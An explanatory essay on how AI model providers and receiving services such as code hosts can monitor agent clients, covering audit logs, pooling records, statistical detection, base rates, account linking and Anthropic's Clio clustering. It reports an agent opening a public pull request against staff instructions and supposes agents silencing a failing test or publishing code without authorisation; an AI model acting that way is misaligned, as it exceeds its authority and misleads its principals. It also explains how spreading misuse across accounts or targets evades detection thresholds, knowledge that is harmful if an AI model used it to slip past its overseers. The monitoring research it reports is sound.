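# What Service Providers Can Learn from Many AI Agent Clients, and Which Signals They Should Monitor

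## Agent clients, the services they use and the records they leave

An AI agent is software in which a language model uses tools as well as answering questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. Many of those actions involve sending requests to somebody else's website. An agent that does this on behalf of a person or organisation, its *principal*, is an *agent client* of that website.

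Two kinds of company hold records of what an agent client does. The *model provider* serves the AI model the agent runs on. The *receiving service* is the website, API or platform the agent acts on, such as a code host or a bank. A large company of either kind deals with thousands of agent clients at once and can analyse their records together (*pooling*), which no single client can do. How much it can learn from pooling depends first on what the records contain.

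### One bug fix, two sets of records

Take an engineer whose team keeps its code on GitHub, a code host. A test of the login code has started to fail. She opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on her laptop and types "Fix the failing test in tests/auth_test.py". (The instruction comes from a sample transcript in Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, documentation for companies that want to review what their staff do with Claude.)

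The model runs on Anthropic's servers and has no direct access to the laptop, so the program on the laptop sends the instruction to Anthropic. The model returns a line of text and a tool call, which is a structured request to read the test file. The program reads the file from disk and sends the contents back as a tool result. This exchange repeats, normally with an edit and another test run, until the model returns a final message. In the sample, that message comes 27 seconds after the instruction and gives a stale expiry timestamp in the test as the cause of the failure.

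Every cycle of this loop passes through Anthropic, which can therefore record the prompts, replies, tool calls and their results. For companies that have switched on its compliance interface, Anthropic assembles these into a transcript without installing anything on the device. The transcript does not include local files that the session never sent. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives 30 days as the standard retention period for commercial customers, while transcripts captured for compliance are kept for six years by default. Some customers have a contract for *zero data retention*, under which the model provider stores no prompts or outputs after processing a request. Claude Code also keeps its own plain-text transcript on the laptop for 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

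GitHub has little record of this work. It logs when someone copies the repository to the laptop (a clone), uploads the changed code (a push) or opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change. Clone and push records are available through GitHub's interface for only seven days, according to Splunk, which makes log-analysis software. GitHub keeps the events in its main audit log for 180 days. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization*, a typical entry contains the time, the account, the repository, the access token with its permissions, and the "user agent", a line with which client software identifies itself. GitHub also has the code, but not the engineer's instruction.

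The difference in volume is large. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that a typical session had about four turns, and that each prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. That is roughly 40 actions per session, of which the code host in the engineer's case would see perhaps three.

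Both sets of documentation describe logs that customers can see, so the companies hold at least this much data and may hold more. But some facts are not in any log. The timestamp in the test may have been stale, or the test may have caught a real fault in the login code and the agent silenced the test. That depends on what the team wanted the code to do, and nobody may have written that down. In its autonomy study, Anthropic likewise could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work.

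The gap narrows when one company both runs the agent and receives its work. GitHub's coding agent lists the person who assigned the task as co-author of each commit (a saved change), and GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes a permanent link from the commit to the session that produced it. GitHub also gives enterprise customers the prompts, responses and tool calls through a preview announced in *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). An agent that runs on a laptop with the engineer's own token gets no such label, so its activity can look much like the engineer's in the host's log.

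### Sessions, signals and linked accounts

A *session* is one continuous run of an agent on a task, made up of many requests. To record a session, a provider has to link those requests. This is easy for Claude Code, because the program sends a session identifier. For agents that GitHub recognises, *Audit log events for agents* lists a field for the session and another for the user who started it. But thousands of companies build their own agents on Anthropic's public API, and Anthropic reported no reliable way to tell which of those agents' requests belong together, so it had to study them one tool call at a time. Anthropic therefore had complete sessions for Claude Code, which is mostly used for programming, but only individual tool calls for a much wider range of work.

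A *signal* is a measurable feature of recorded behaviour that changes the probability that something has gone wrong. Anthropic treated errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and user complaints as evidence of trouble in a coding session. On the host's side, GitHub's *Monitor agentic activity* describes a filter for sessions that failed, timed out or were cancelled. A signal does not prove that something has gone wrong. The engineer's session began with a failed test, although nothing was wrong with the agent.

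*Account linking* means inferring that one actor runs several accounts, for example because the accounts share a payment card or send the same unusual requests in the same order. A provider that doesn't link accounts may find nothing suspicious about any one of them.

### Failure, misuse and out-of-scope action

A *failure* occurs when an agent does not do what its principal asked, or does damage in trying, without anyone intending harm. The engineer's agent would fail if it made the test pass by deleting the check that had caught a real fault.

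*Misuse* requires a principal with a forbidden purpose. For example, someone might tell an agent to write a function that steals API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another) and disguise it as an ordinary feature of a program. Anthropic sorted a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API into clusters and found one that fit this description, although it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were tests of the model.

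An *out-of-scope action* is something an agent does that neither its principal nor the service authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial in which staff told an agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent instead followed the benchmark's published instructions and opened a public pull request on GitHub. A host like GitHub cannot tell from an ordinary pull request that the agent's instructions ruled it out.

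Now suppose that GitHub logs three events within five minutes. An account with a valid token clones a private repository, creates a new public one, and pushes the same files to it. All of the following would produce that log:

- The principal asked for a private backup, and the agent chose the wrong visibility setting. This is a failure.
- The principal stole the token and told the agent to leak the code, which is misuse.
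- The principal asked only for a bug fix. The agent could not run the test locally, so it published the code to let an outside testing service run it. Nobody had authorised that.
- The company has decided to release its code as open source, and nothing is wrong. A flag here would be a *false positive*, a flag raised on legitimate behaviour.

The valid token shows only that the account had permission, not which of the four cases applies. A model provider is better placed to tell them apart because the instruction would usually differ between them, although a thief can word it as a routine open-source release. The right response depends on the case. A provider that suspects a mistake would alert the principal, but that is a poor way to deal with a thief.

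### Javadi and colleagues' proposal for "AI as a service"

The idea that a provider should search its own records for signs of trouble is older than today's agents. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, applied it to companies that charge customers per request to use ready-made models for tasks such as translation, speech and face recognition. Customers could sign up in a few clicks, so the provider might never learn what they were building. One customer could use an object-recognition service to run a warehouse, while another used the same service for video surveillance.

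They suggested that monitoring for misuse could build on the metering providers already did for billing, without much extra cost. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all charged for these services by use, with small differences in what counted as a unit, so all three had to count transactions. A second component would then analyse the metering data and raise alerts.

Javadi and colleagues sorted the available data into the raw material of each transaction (metadata, request and response), the by-products of processing it, and data that the provider derives afterwards. Their scheme fits the engineer's bug fix fairly well:

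| Class of audit data | Face-recognition service | Coding agent: model provider | Coding agent: code host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Start time, IP address, input size, resource use | Account, product, model, time of each call | Account, token, user agent, repository, time |
| Request | Image or video | Prompts and tool results | Pushed code, text of the pull request |
| Response | Faces detected | Replies and tool calls | Files and pages sent back |
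| Processing by-products | Numerical encodings of faces | The model's reasoning before its reply | Alerts from automatic code scanning |
| Derived data | Models of typical usage | Ratings of whether a session succeeded | Session counts for each agent |

The last cell is a recent addition. Until August 2026, GitHub's usage metrics in effect counted all agent activity together. GitHub then added a separate count for each third-party agent it recognises (*Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity*, 2026).

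With the data in hand, a provider can look for misuse by two routes. One is to write down in advance what a known risk would look like. For face recognition, Javadi and colleagues suggested these indicators:

- A high rate of requests may point to surveillance of a population. Microsoft already limited the rate for its face service.
- Many faces in one image suggest that the customer is analysing crowds. Amazon stopped at 100 faces per image, though the paper leaves open whether surveillance was the reason.
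- Many different faces over time again suggest surveillance. A provider could simply count them, or it could store the images, which is more intrusive.
- Repeated searches for the same face, in images from different settings, suggest that someone is tracking a particular person.
- Certain objects can give away a controversial application. Placards and a large number of faces in the same picture might mean that the customer is screening a protest, and to notice this the provider must combine records from two of its services.

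The other route is to build a profile of normal usage and look for departures from it, much as security teams look for odd network traffic after a break-in. This requires no list of known risks. The provider can compare a customer with its own past, and a sudden jump in its use of face recognition may deserve a look. The provider can also compare the customer with other customers, assuming that most of them behave properly. Only this second comparison requires pooling data across customers. It can also flag an honest customer with an unusual business, and it would miss a form of misuse that became common.

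The paper also touches on account linking. A customer may send a model many queries to reconstruct its training data, and Javadi and colleagues note that such an attack may need coordination across multiple accounts.

The paper presents all of this as a concept and reports no experiment. It calls its indicators suggestive of misuse at best, leaves testing their accuracy to later work, and raises objections based on data protection and liability law.

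### What changes when the client is an agent

A rented face-recognition model handles one request and returns one answer. An agent chains requests, and that upsets several of the 2020 indicators.

Request rate loses the most value as a signal. A burst of activity that would once have suggested a large operation may now come from one person working for an afternoon. Volume also rises with the user's skill. Anthropic found about five actions per prompt in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice and 12 where the user seemed to be an expert, so a simple volume threshold would tend to flag expert users.

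Comparing a customer's activity with its own past also becomes harder, because legitimate use can change within months. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, according to the same study. Anthropic reported in its autonomy study that the longest stretches of unattended work (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds, so a profile from the autumn would still have fitted the length of most stretches in January, but not the very longest, which are the ones a search for unusual behaviour picks out.

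Javadi and colleagues could assume that a customer's requests reflected the customer's intentions. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, however, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. The agent therefore chooses much of what a service receives, and a bad request no longer implies that the customer had bad intentions. This is why the 2020 scheme from Javadi and colleagues has no counterpart to out-of-scope action.

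Finally, a provider often needs to judge the whole sequence of an agent's steps. OpenAI reports that each step can look acceptable even when together they lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. To catch this, a provider must first join the requests into a session, and a receiving service may have only three of the 40 in that session.

We therefore need to use the evidence on pooling to answer three practical questions. The first is what a provider can find in the records of thousands of agent clients that it would miss in one client's records, and whether this differs between a company that reads prompts and one that sees only pushes and payments. The second is how often a flag is right, which depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all sessions or accounts in which the event occurs. The third is whether a provider may read the transcript, slow the agent down, cut it off,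 warn the principal or tell other providers when the flagged account could belong to a thief, a careless agent or a company releasing its own code.

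## What pooling many clients' records can and cannot show in theory

An event that a single client would rarely encounter can appear often in the pooled records of many clients. Drexler (2019) applied this reasoning to AI agents in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report on how advanced AI might develop. Discussions of advanced AI had mostly assumed that each agent would learn from its own experience, as people do. Drexler gave self-driving cars as a counterexample. Tesla was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and it improved them through a central development process that drew on the driving of many vehicles.

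N agents that do similar work and pool their experience need only 1/N of the time to gather a given amount of it. Drexler adds that if the developer promptly corrects the cause of each new error, an agent's chance of meeting a given error is at most 1/N, because one agent runs into it and the others get the fix. With 10,000 agents, that is 0.01%. But if 50 of them hit the error before the fix arrives, the chance is 0.5%, and an error that nobody recognises never gets fixed. Drexler argued for the 1/N limit but did not measure it. Measurements are available for ordinary software, where Microsoft began pooling crash reports in 1999.

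### How Microsoft sorted crash reports from a billion computers

Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues (2009), in *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, describe ten years of Windows Error Reporting, which by then ran on about a billion computers. It works roughly as follows:

1. When a program crashes, the computer labels the crash with the program's name and version, the component at fault and the position of the crashing instruction inside that component. Reports with the same label go into the same "bucket", which ideally corresponds to one bug.
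2. If the user agrees, the computer sends the label to Microsoft. In over 90% of cases Microsoft already has enough data on that bucket and only adds one to its count.
3. Otherwise Microsoft may ask for an extract of the computer's memory. Its servers apply some 500 rules of thumb to the extract and may move the report to another bucket. For example, they never blame a standard routine for copying memory, even if the crash happened there.
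4. Programmers sort the buckets by size and start with the largest.

Sorting by size helps because a few bugs cause many of the problems. In a preview of Office 2010, the top 20 bugs accounted for 30% to 50% of all reports, according to a shorter version of the same paper. Fixing those bugs moves the rarer ones to the top. The system also isolated bugs that had been in Windows NT and Office for over five years and were too rare to isolate in the laboratory.

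Pooled records also let a provider compare the clients that have a problem with all clients. Microsoft once received many reports of a fault in its own event-tracing code. Glerum and colleagues found that 96% of the crashing computers had a particular device driver from another company, while a far smaller share of all computers had it. That company then found the bug in its driver.

The same comparison would work for agents. Suppose that 100 of 10 million sessions fail in the same way, that 96 of those 100 used a particular plug-in, and that a fifth of all sessions used it. The failure rate is then 96 in 2 million with the plug-in and 4 in 8 million without it, which makes it 96 times as high with the plug-in. A client that always uses the plug-in can't make this comparison from its own records, because it has no sessions without the plug-in.

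Grouping the reports was the weak point. For PowerPoint, up to 37% of reports may have been put in the wrong bucket, mostly because one bug was spread over several buckets and so looked rarer than it was. Agent failures are probably harder to group, since a session that deletes the wrong file has no crashing instruction to group it by. A model provider could group failures by tool, error message and preceding steps, but a code host might have only the request type and an error code, and often there is no error at all.

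### Finding the behaviour that goes with failure

Crash reports cover only failed runs. In *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling*, Liblit, Aiken and colleagues (2003) pointed out that without records of successful runs, it is hard to tell behaviour that causes a crash from behaviour common to all runs. They proposed that programs check various conditions while running, but only at one in 100 opportunities, chosen at random. Each user's computer then does little extra work, while the combined records from all users still cover the program.

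Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005), in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, turned such records into a ranked list of likely causes. They compute three numbers for each condition P:

- Failure(P) is the share of runs that failed among those in which P was true.
- Context(P) is the share that failed among all runs that checked P, whether it was true or not.
- Increase(P) is Failure(P) minus Context(P).

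Subtracting Context from Failure can screen out events that happen too late to have caused the failure. Suppose 10,000 agent sessions reach the point of changing a database and 300 of them fail, so Context is 3%. In 1,000 of these sessions the agent skipped the backup, and 200 of those fail, so Failure is 20% and Increase is 17 percentage points. Now suppose that agents run a restore command only after they have already broken the database. Every session in which the restore prints a warning has failed, so Failure is 100%. But every session that reached the restore had already failed, with or without a warning, so Context is also 100% and Increase is zero.

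The algorithm keeps a condition only if the 95% confidence interval of its Increase lies above zero. It then has to rank what remains, and neither obvious ranking works. Conditions that are true in the most failing runs tend to be true in most successful runs too, while those with the highest Increase often cover only a handful of failures. Liblit and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is high only if both parts are high:

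Importance(P) = 2 / [1/Increase(P) + log(all failing runs)/log(failing runs with P)]

Three conditions from their test on MOSS, a program that detects software plagiarism, show the effect. The last column follows from their formula and the test's 5,598 failing runs.

| Condition that ranks first by | Failing runs with it | Successful runs with it | Increase | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of failing runs | 5,045 | 22,554 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
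| Increase | 23 | 0 | 0.935 | 0.52 |
| Importance | 1,585 | 0 | 0.824 | 0.84 |

After choosing the top condition, the algorithm discards every run in which that condition was true, then ranks the remaining conditions again using the runs that are left. This imitates fixing the bug and stops a common bug from hiding a rare one.

For the test, the researchers put nine known bugs into MOSS and ran it on about 32,000 random inputs. The first eight conditions on the final list pointed to seven of the bugs, including one that was more than ten times rarer than the most common. Of the other two, one never occurred in the data, and the other occurred but never caused a crash or a wrong result by itself.

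A programmer with limited time can accept missing a harmless bug. A similar miss is more worrying with agents, because an agent that takes an out-of-scope action may still deliver what its principal asked for, and the record would then count as a success. The method also needs a person or program to label each run. One of the nine bugs produced wrong output without a crash, and the researchers caught it by running a correct copy of MOSS alongside. An agent's work usually has no correct copy to compare with.

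### How many sessions it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, so p = 0.00001. The chance that a client with 1,000 sessions encounters it is 1 − (1 − p)^1000, or about 1%. A provider with 10 million sessions can expect 100 cases.

A provider has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case in n sessions when the chance of seeing none, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p, which here is 300,000 sessions. A client that runs 1,000 sessions a month would need 25 years to reach that number, while a provider that handles 10 million a month would need less than a day.

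The rule also works in reverse, so a provider that has checked 300,000 sessions and found no case can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, but not that it is zero.

One case is seldom enough to find a cause. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of sessions, a 95% chance of at least five cases requires about 9.2/p sessions, or roughly 915,000 when p is 1 in 100,000. These figures also assume that the provider recognises every failure. If only one failure in ten leaves a trace in the records, the provider needs ten times as many sessions. This affects receiving services most, because they see so few of an agent's actions.

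### Clients whose sessions fail together

The calculation so far treats sessions as independent, but sessions from the same client share instructions, tools and data, and often fail for the same reason. During a malware outbreak in 2007, relatively few computers raised Microsoft's count of one type of crash from zero to almost 1.2 million a day. Glerum and colleagues mention a single computer that sent 27,000 reports.

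Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which correlation within groups inflates the variance of an estimate. If each client has m sessions and the correlation between two sessions of the same client is r, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the number of independent sessions that would estimate the failure rate just as precisely.

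If 10,000 clients each run 1,000 sessions, and the correlation between sessions from the same client is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. The 10 million sessions then provide as much information about the failure rate as about 196,000 independent ones. The provider still expects 100 failures, but the standard deviation of that count rises from 10 to about 71.

A small correlation can carry this large a penalty because, for a rare failure that only some clients can have, r is roughly the failure rate among those clients. A correlation of 0.05 could mean that a faulty set-up, present at 1 client in 5,000, causes 5% of that client's sessions to fail. Each affected client would then produce about 50 failures, so the 100 expected failures would come from about two clients. There is also a 14% chance that none of the 10,000 clients has the faulty set-up, which would leave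 the pool with no failures of this kind. If sessions were independent, the chance of finding no failures would be negligible.

A provider should therefore count affected clients as well as failures. It also learns more from adding clients than from adding sessions from existing ones. But thousands of clients may run their agents on the same model, and a fault in that model would affect all of them. Their records would be good evidence about that model but not about others.

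### Noticing that a failure has become more common

A new version of a model can change the behaviour of every client's agents on the same day. The provider would like to notice a rise in failures early, without raising an alarm after every bad day. The *cumulative-sum test* does this by adding up small excesses over time. Each day it updates a running total:

S(today) = max[0, S(yesterday) + cases today − k]

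The allowance k lies between the normal daily count and the count the provider wants to detect. On a normal day, the total tends to fall back towards zero. If the daily count rises and stays high, the total climbs, and the provider investigates once it passes a limit h.

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day and normally sees 10 cases of some failure. To detect a rise to 15, it chooses k = 12.5 and h = 10.

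| Day | Cases | Cases minus 12.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 13 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 17 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 15 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The total passes 10 on day 7. A simpler rule of investigating any day with 20 or more cases would not have raised an alarm that week. If cases arrive independently, both rules raise a false alarm roughly once a year. After a real rise to 15 cases a day, the cumulative sum takes about five days on average to raise an alarm, and the simpler rule takes about eight.

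Correlated failures distort this test too, because one client with 50 failures in a day would trigger it immediately. Counting the clients newly affected each day is safer. The normal level also changes as people find new uses for agents, so the provider has to re-estimate it from time to time. If it does so too often, it will mistake a slow deterioration for the normal level.

### Forecasting behaviour that has not yet appeared

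The methods above need at least one case to work on, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict bad outputs before a model has produced any in ordinary testing. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a single reply shows only whether it misbehaved on that occasion. Many replies, or the probabilities the model assigns to its words, show how likely it was to misbehave. The paper calls this likelihood the query's *elicitation probability*.

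Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method extrapolates from those. The researchers measured the probabilities for between 100 and 1,000 queries and took the ten highest. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. Extending the line predicts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

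For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds. If the pattern continues, the probability is about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly with queries that asked Claude models how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried for this task. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries were too low in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than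 it is.

They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query looks bad. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance that at least one elicits it is about 63%.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to agents. The researchers tested single replies and multiple-choice questions, not long tasks with tools. Measuring an elicitation probability for an agent might require running a whole session hundreds of times. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, but people who want to misuse a model change their approach when it fails. The researchers suggest using the forecasts for live monitoring but did not test that. Only a model provider could use the method, since a code host cannot rerun the agent that sent it a pull request.

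### Why most flags for rare misuse are wrong

Suppose that 100 of 10 million sessions involve misuse, and that a detector catches 99% of misuse sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate sessions. (These rates are invented and generous to the detector.) The detector flags 99 misuse sessions and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so about 1 in 100 flags is correct.

Of every 100 flags, 99 are wrong because the base rate of misuse is low. A larger pool does not help, because doubling the number of sessions doubles both the correct and the false flags. Catching more misuse hardly helps either, since there is only one more misuse session to catch. For half its flags to be right, the detector would have to cut its rate of false flags a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000. Whether a provider can accept the current share of wrong flags depends on what it does to a flagged account.

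A provider can do much better by counting flags per account. Suppose that the 10 million sessions come from 200,000 accounts with 50 sessions each. If false flags fall at random, an innocent account averages 0.05 false flags. By the binomial formula, its chance of getting three or more is about 0.002%. In an account where the detector flags a fifth of the sessions, the chance of three or more flags is over 99%.

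If the 100 misuse sessions come from ten accounts with ten sessions each, a threshold of three flags per account catches practically all ten, along with about four innocent accounts. About 71% of the flagged accounts (10 of 14) are then misusing the service, whereas only 1 in 100 of the sessions flagged by the same detector involved misuse.

This result assumes that false flags are independent, so that one false flag on an account doesn't make another more likely. Professional security testers violate this assumption because their agents scan networks and write exploit code every day, with the system owners' permission. Suppose that 200 of the 200,000 accounts belong to such testers and that the detector flags a fifth of their sessions. Those sessions produce only 2,000 of the 10,000 false flags, and the detector's average error rate stays at 0.1%. But nearly all 200 testers now pass the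 threshold, and the provider is right about fewer than 5% of the accounts it flags.

A higher threshold would not separate the testers from the ten misusers, because the detector flags both at the same rate. To tell them apart, the provider needs other information, such as proof that the target's owner agreed to the test. A provider therefore cannot predict how a detector will perform on accounts from its average error rate over sessions. It also has to know whose legitimate sessions the detector flags.

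### One actor with many accounts

An actor who knows about the threshold can avoid it by opening more accounts. Suppose one actor spreads the 100 misuse sessions across 100 accounts, one in each, and fills each account's other 49 sessions with ordinary work. Each account gets about one correct flag and needs two false ones to reach the threshold of three, which happens in about 0.1% of cases. The provider will probably catch none of the 100 accounts and will still flag about four innocent ones.

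If the provider can link the accounts, the pattern is obvious, because their 5,000 sessions contain about 104 flags when it would expect only 5 false ones. But the threshold of three is too low for a group of that size. A hundred innocent accounts that happen to share an office network would also average 5 false flags, and would reach three almost 90% of the time. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.002%, the threshold for 5,000 sessions has to rise to 17. Wrong links can combine flags from unrelated people, or dilute an actor's flags with other people's ordinary sessions.

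A provider may also be able to find the actor without linking accounts, by grouping flags by the target of the attack, much as Microsoft grouped crashes by the component at fault. If the 10,000 false flags are spread over 5,000 targets, a typical target has two, and one with about 100 flags stands out even though each flag comes from a different account. Popular targets attract more false flags, so the provider would have to compare each target's count with its usual level. An actor who also spreads the attacks over 100 targets would defeat this method too, and the provider would have to find something else the sessions have in common.

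## Studies of usage logs held by model providers

Counting flags by account or by target works only if the provider already knows what to flag. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that works without a predefined list of what to flag. It groups conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by subject, so staff can review a few thousand groups instead of millions of messages. The paper mostly covers chats, but Anthropic has since used the same approach to study its coding agent and the tool calls that other companies' agents make through its public API.

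### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio takes a sample of conversations and processes it in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user asked for and in what language. Simple facts, such as the number of messages, need no model.
2. Clio turns the description of the request into a list of numbers (an *embedding*), so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into clusters, often thousands of them.
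3. A model reads a sample of the descriptions in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
4. The model groups related clusters under broader headings, and groups those headings again.
5. Staff browse the clusters as a map or a tree. They can colour them by any of the other answers, for example by how often Claude refused the request.

In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chats, a user asked how to reduce graphics processor use while fine-tuning a language model. Clio summarised the request in one sentence and put it in a cluster about developing language models. That cluster went under machine learning, which went under a broad heading for explaining concepts and solving problems. Misuse would be easiest to spot in the lowest clusters, since the top headings are too general.

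Clio removes identifying details in stages. The model omits private information from the descriptions and cluster summaries, Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check deletes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the share with private information fell from about 10% in the raw text to 1.5% in the descriptions and 0% in the cluster summaries. But for safety investigations, Anthropic skips the minimum cluster size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts.

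Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analyzing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) each. Agent sessions would cost more because they are longer. Anthropic reports that Claude writes about 2,400 words per turn in Claude Code, or nearly 10,000 words in a typical four-turn session, not counting the files it reads.

### How far to trust the clusters

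To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio grouped the conversations into small clusters by itself and assigned each cluster to one of the 20 subjects. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it placed 84% correctly. The researchers think Claude's tendency to avoid such material partly explains the lower accuracy.

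They also checked real data by hand and found that 96% of 200 summaries were accurate. Half of the summaries came from conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. About 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

These tests measured how well Clio recognises the subject of a conversation. A provider that monitors agents also needs to know how they behaved, for example whether they ignored an instruction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using the published accuracy figures for questions about behaviour, because the original tests did not cover them.

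The same document describes several ways in which the labels can mislead. Claude will report a fault in every conversation if the question asks for one and does not allow the answer "none". The instructions for naming clusters favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using clusters to find which kinds of problem occur, and classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common they are.

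Clio is also poor at finding rare events, as its creators acknowledge. If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a random sample of a million contains about ten cases. The cost estimate above is based on clusters of 100 conversations, so those ten would probably be grouped into a larger cluster about something else. The provider can first select conversations of a certain type, but then it has to know roughly which type is likely to contain the behaviour.

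### What Clio found

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases in which a suspicious cluster led Anthropic to remove accounts:

- Many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the individual conversations broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts and concluded that they were part of a coordinated operation.
- Many accounts used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic does not usually remove an account for a single violation of this kind. It did so here because the accounts were coordinated.
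- Several accounts produced a large amount of traffic that looked suspicious, and Anthropic found that they were reselling access to Claude.

In the first two cases, Clio in effect linked accounts whose users made similar requests. If an actor spreads misuse thinly over many accounts, Clio may therefore still group the sessions into one cluster, as long as the requests are similar. Rewording the requests is not enough to avoid this, because Clio compares meanings. Several of the removed accounts used formats that a simple search for matching text would have missed.

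The cases show that the method can find coordinated abuse that nobody would notice in a single conversation. Its reliability is unclear from these cases because the paper doesn't report how many accounts were involved or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent. Staff reviewed the suspicious clusters by hand, and Anthropic took no automatic action based on Clio alone.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop, and it also used Clio to look for unexpected risks after that release. Claude picked out conversations in which it had operated a computer, and Clio then clustered them. The safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and to act against some accounts. Before the American elections that year, the team did the same with conversations about politics and voting.

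There is little evidence that these searches uncovered unforeseen risks. The paper names no new risk from the desktop launch, and most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already prohibited.

The third use was to find errors in Anthropic's existing classifiers. Claude rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures were generally consistent, with a correlation of 0.71, and where they differed, one of them was probably wrong.

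This showed that the classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and harmless programming questions related to security. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

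A provider that counts flags per account needs this information. However, the comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it cannot reveal errors that Claude and the classifiers share. On the 200 conversations checked by hand, Claude's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings, which is good but does not rule out such errors.

### Turn length, approval and interruption

Anthropic's autonomy study of February 2026 applied this kind of analysis to agents. It used complete Claude Code sessions and separate tool calls from the public API, but only the sessions could show how long an agent worked on its own and how people supervised it.

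The study measured a turn from the moment Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest turns nearly doubled in length by January 2026, growing steadily across model releases. Better models alone would have produced jumps at each release, so Anthropic suspects that experienced users also came to trust the agent more and gave it larger tasks. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the decline may have come from these new users and from people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

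Turn length therefore depends on who uses the agent and what for, as well as on how fast the model runs. A long turn can come from an agent stuck in a loop or from one in the middle of a large, well-planned job. The study did not compare the outcomes of long and short turns, so it does not support treating a long turn by itself as a signal. A sudden change in turn length right after a release would be worth investigating if the users and the kind of work had stayed the same.

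Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the setting. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Automatic approval is weak evidence that something has gone wrong, but it means nobody will stop a bad action before it happens, which affects how quickly the provider should react to other signals.

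Interruptions are closer to evidence of trouble. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving every step to watching and stepping in. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

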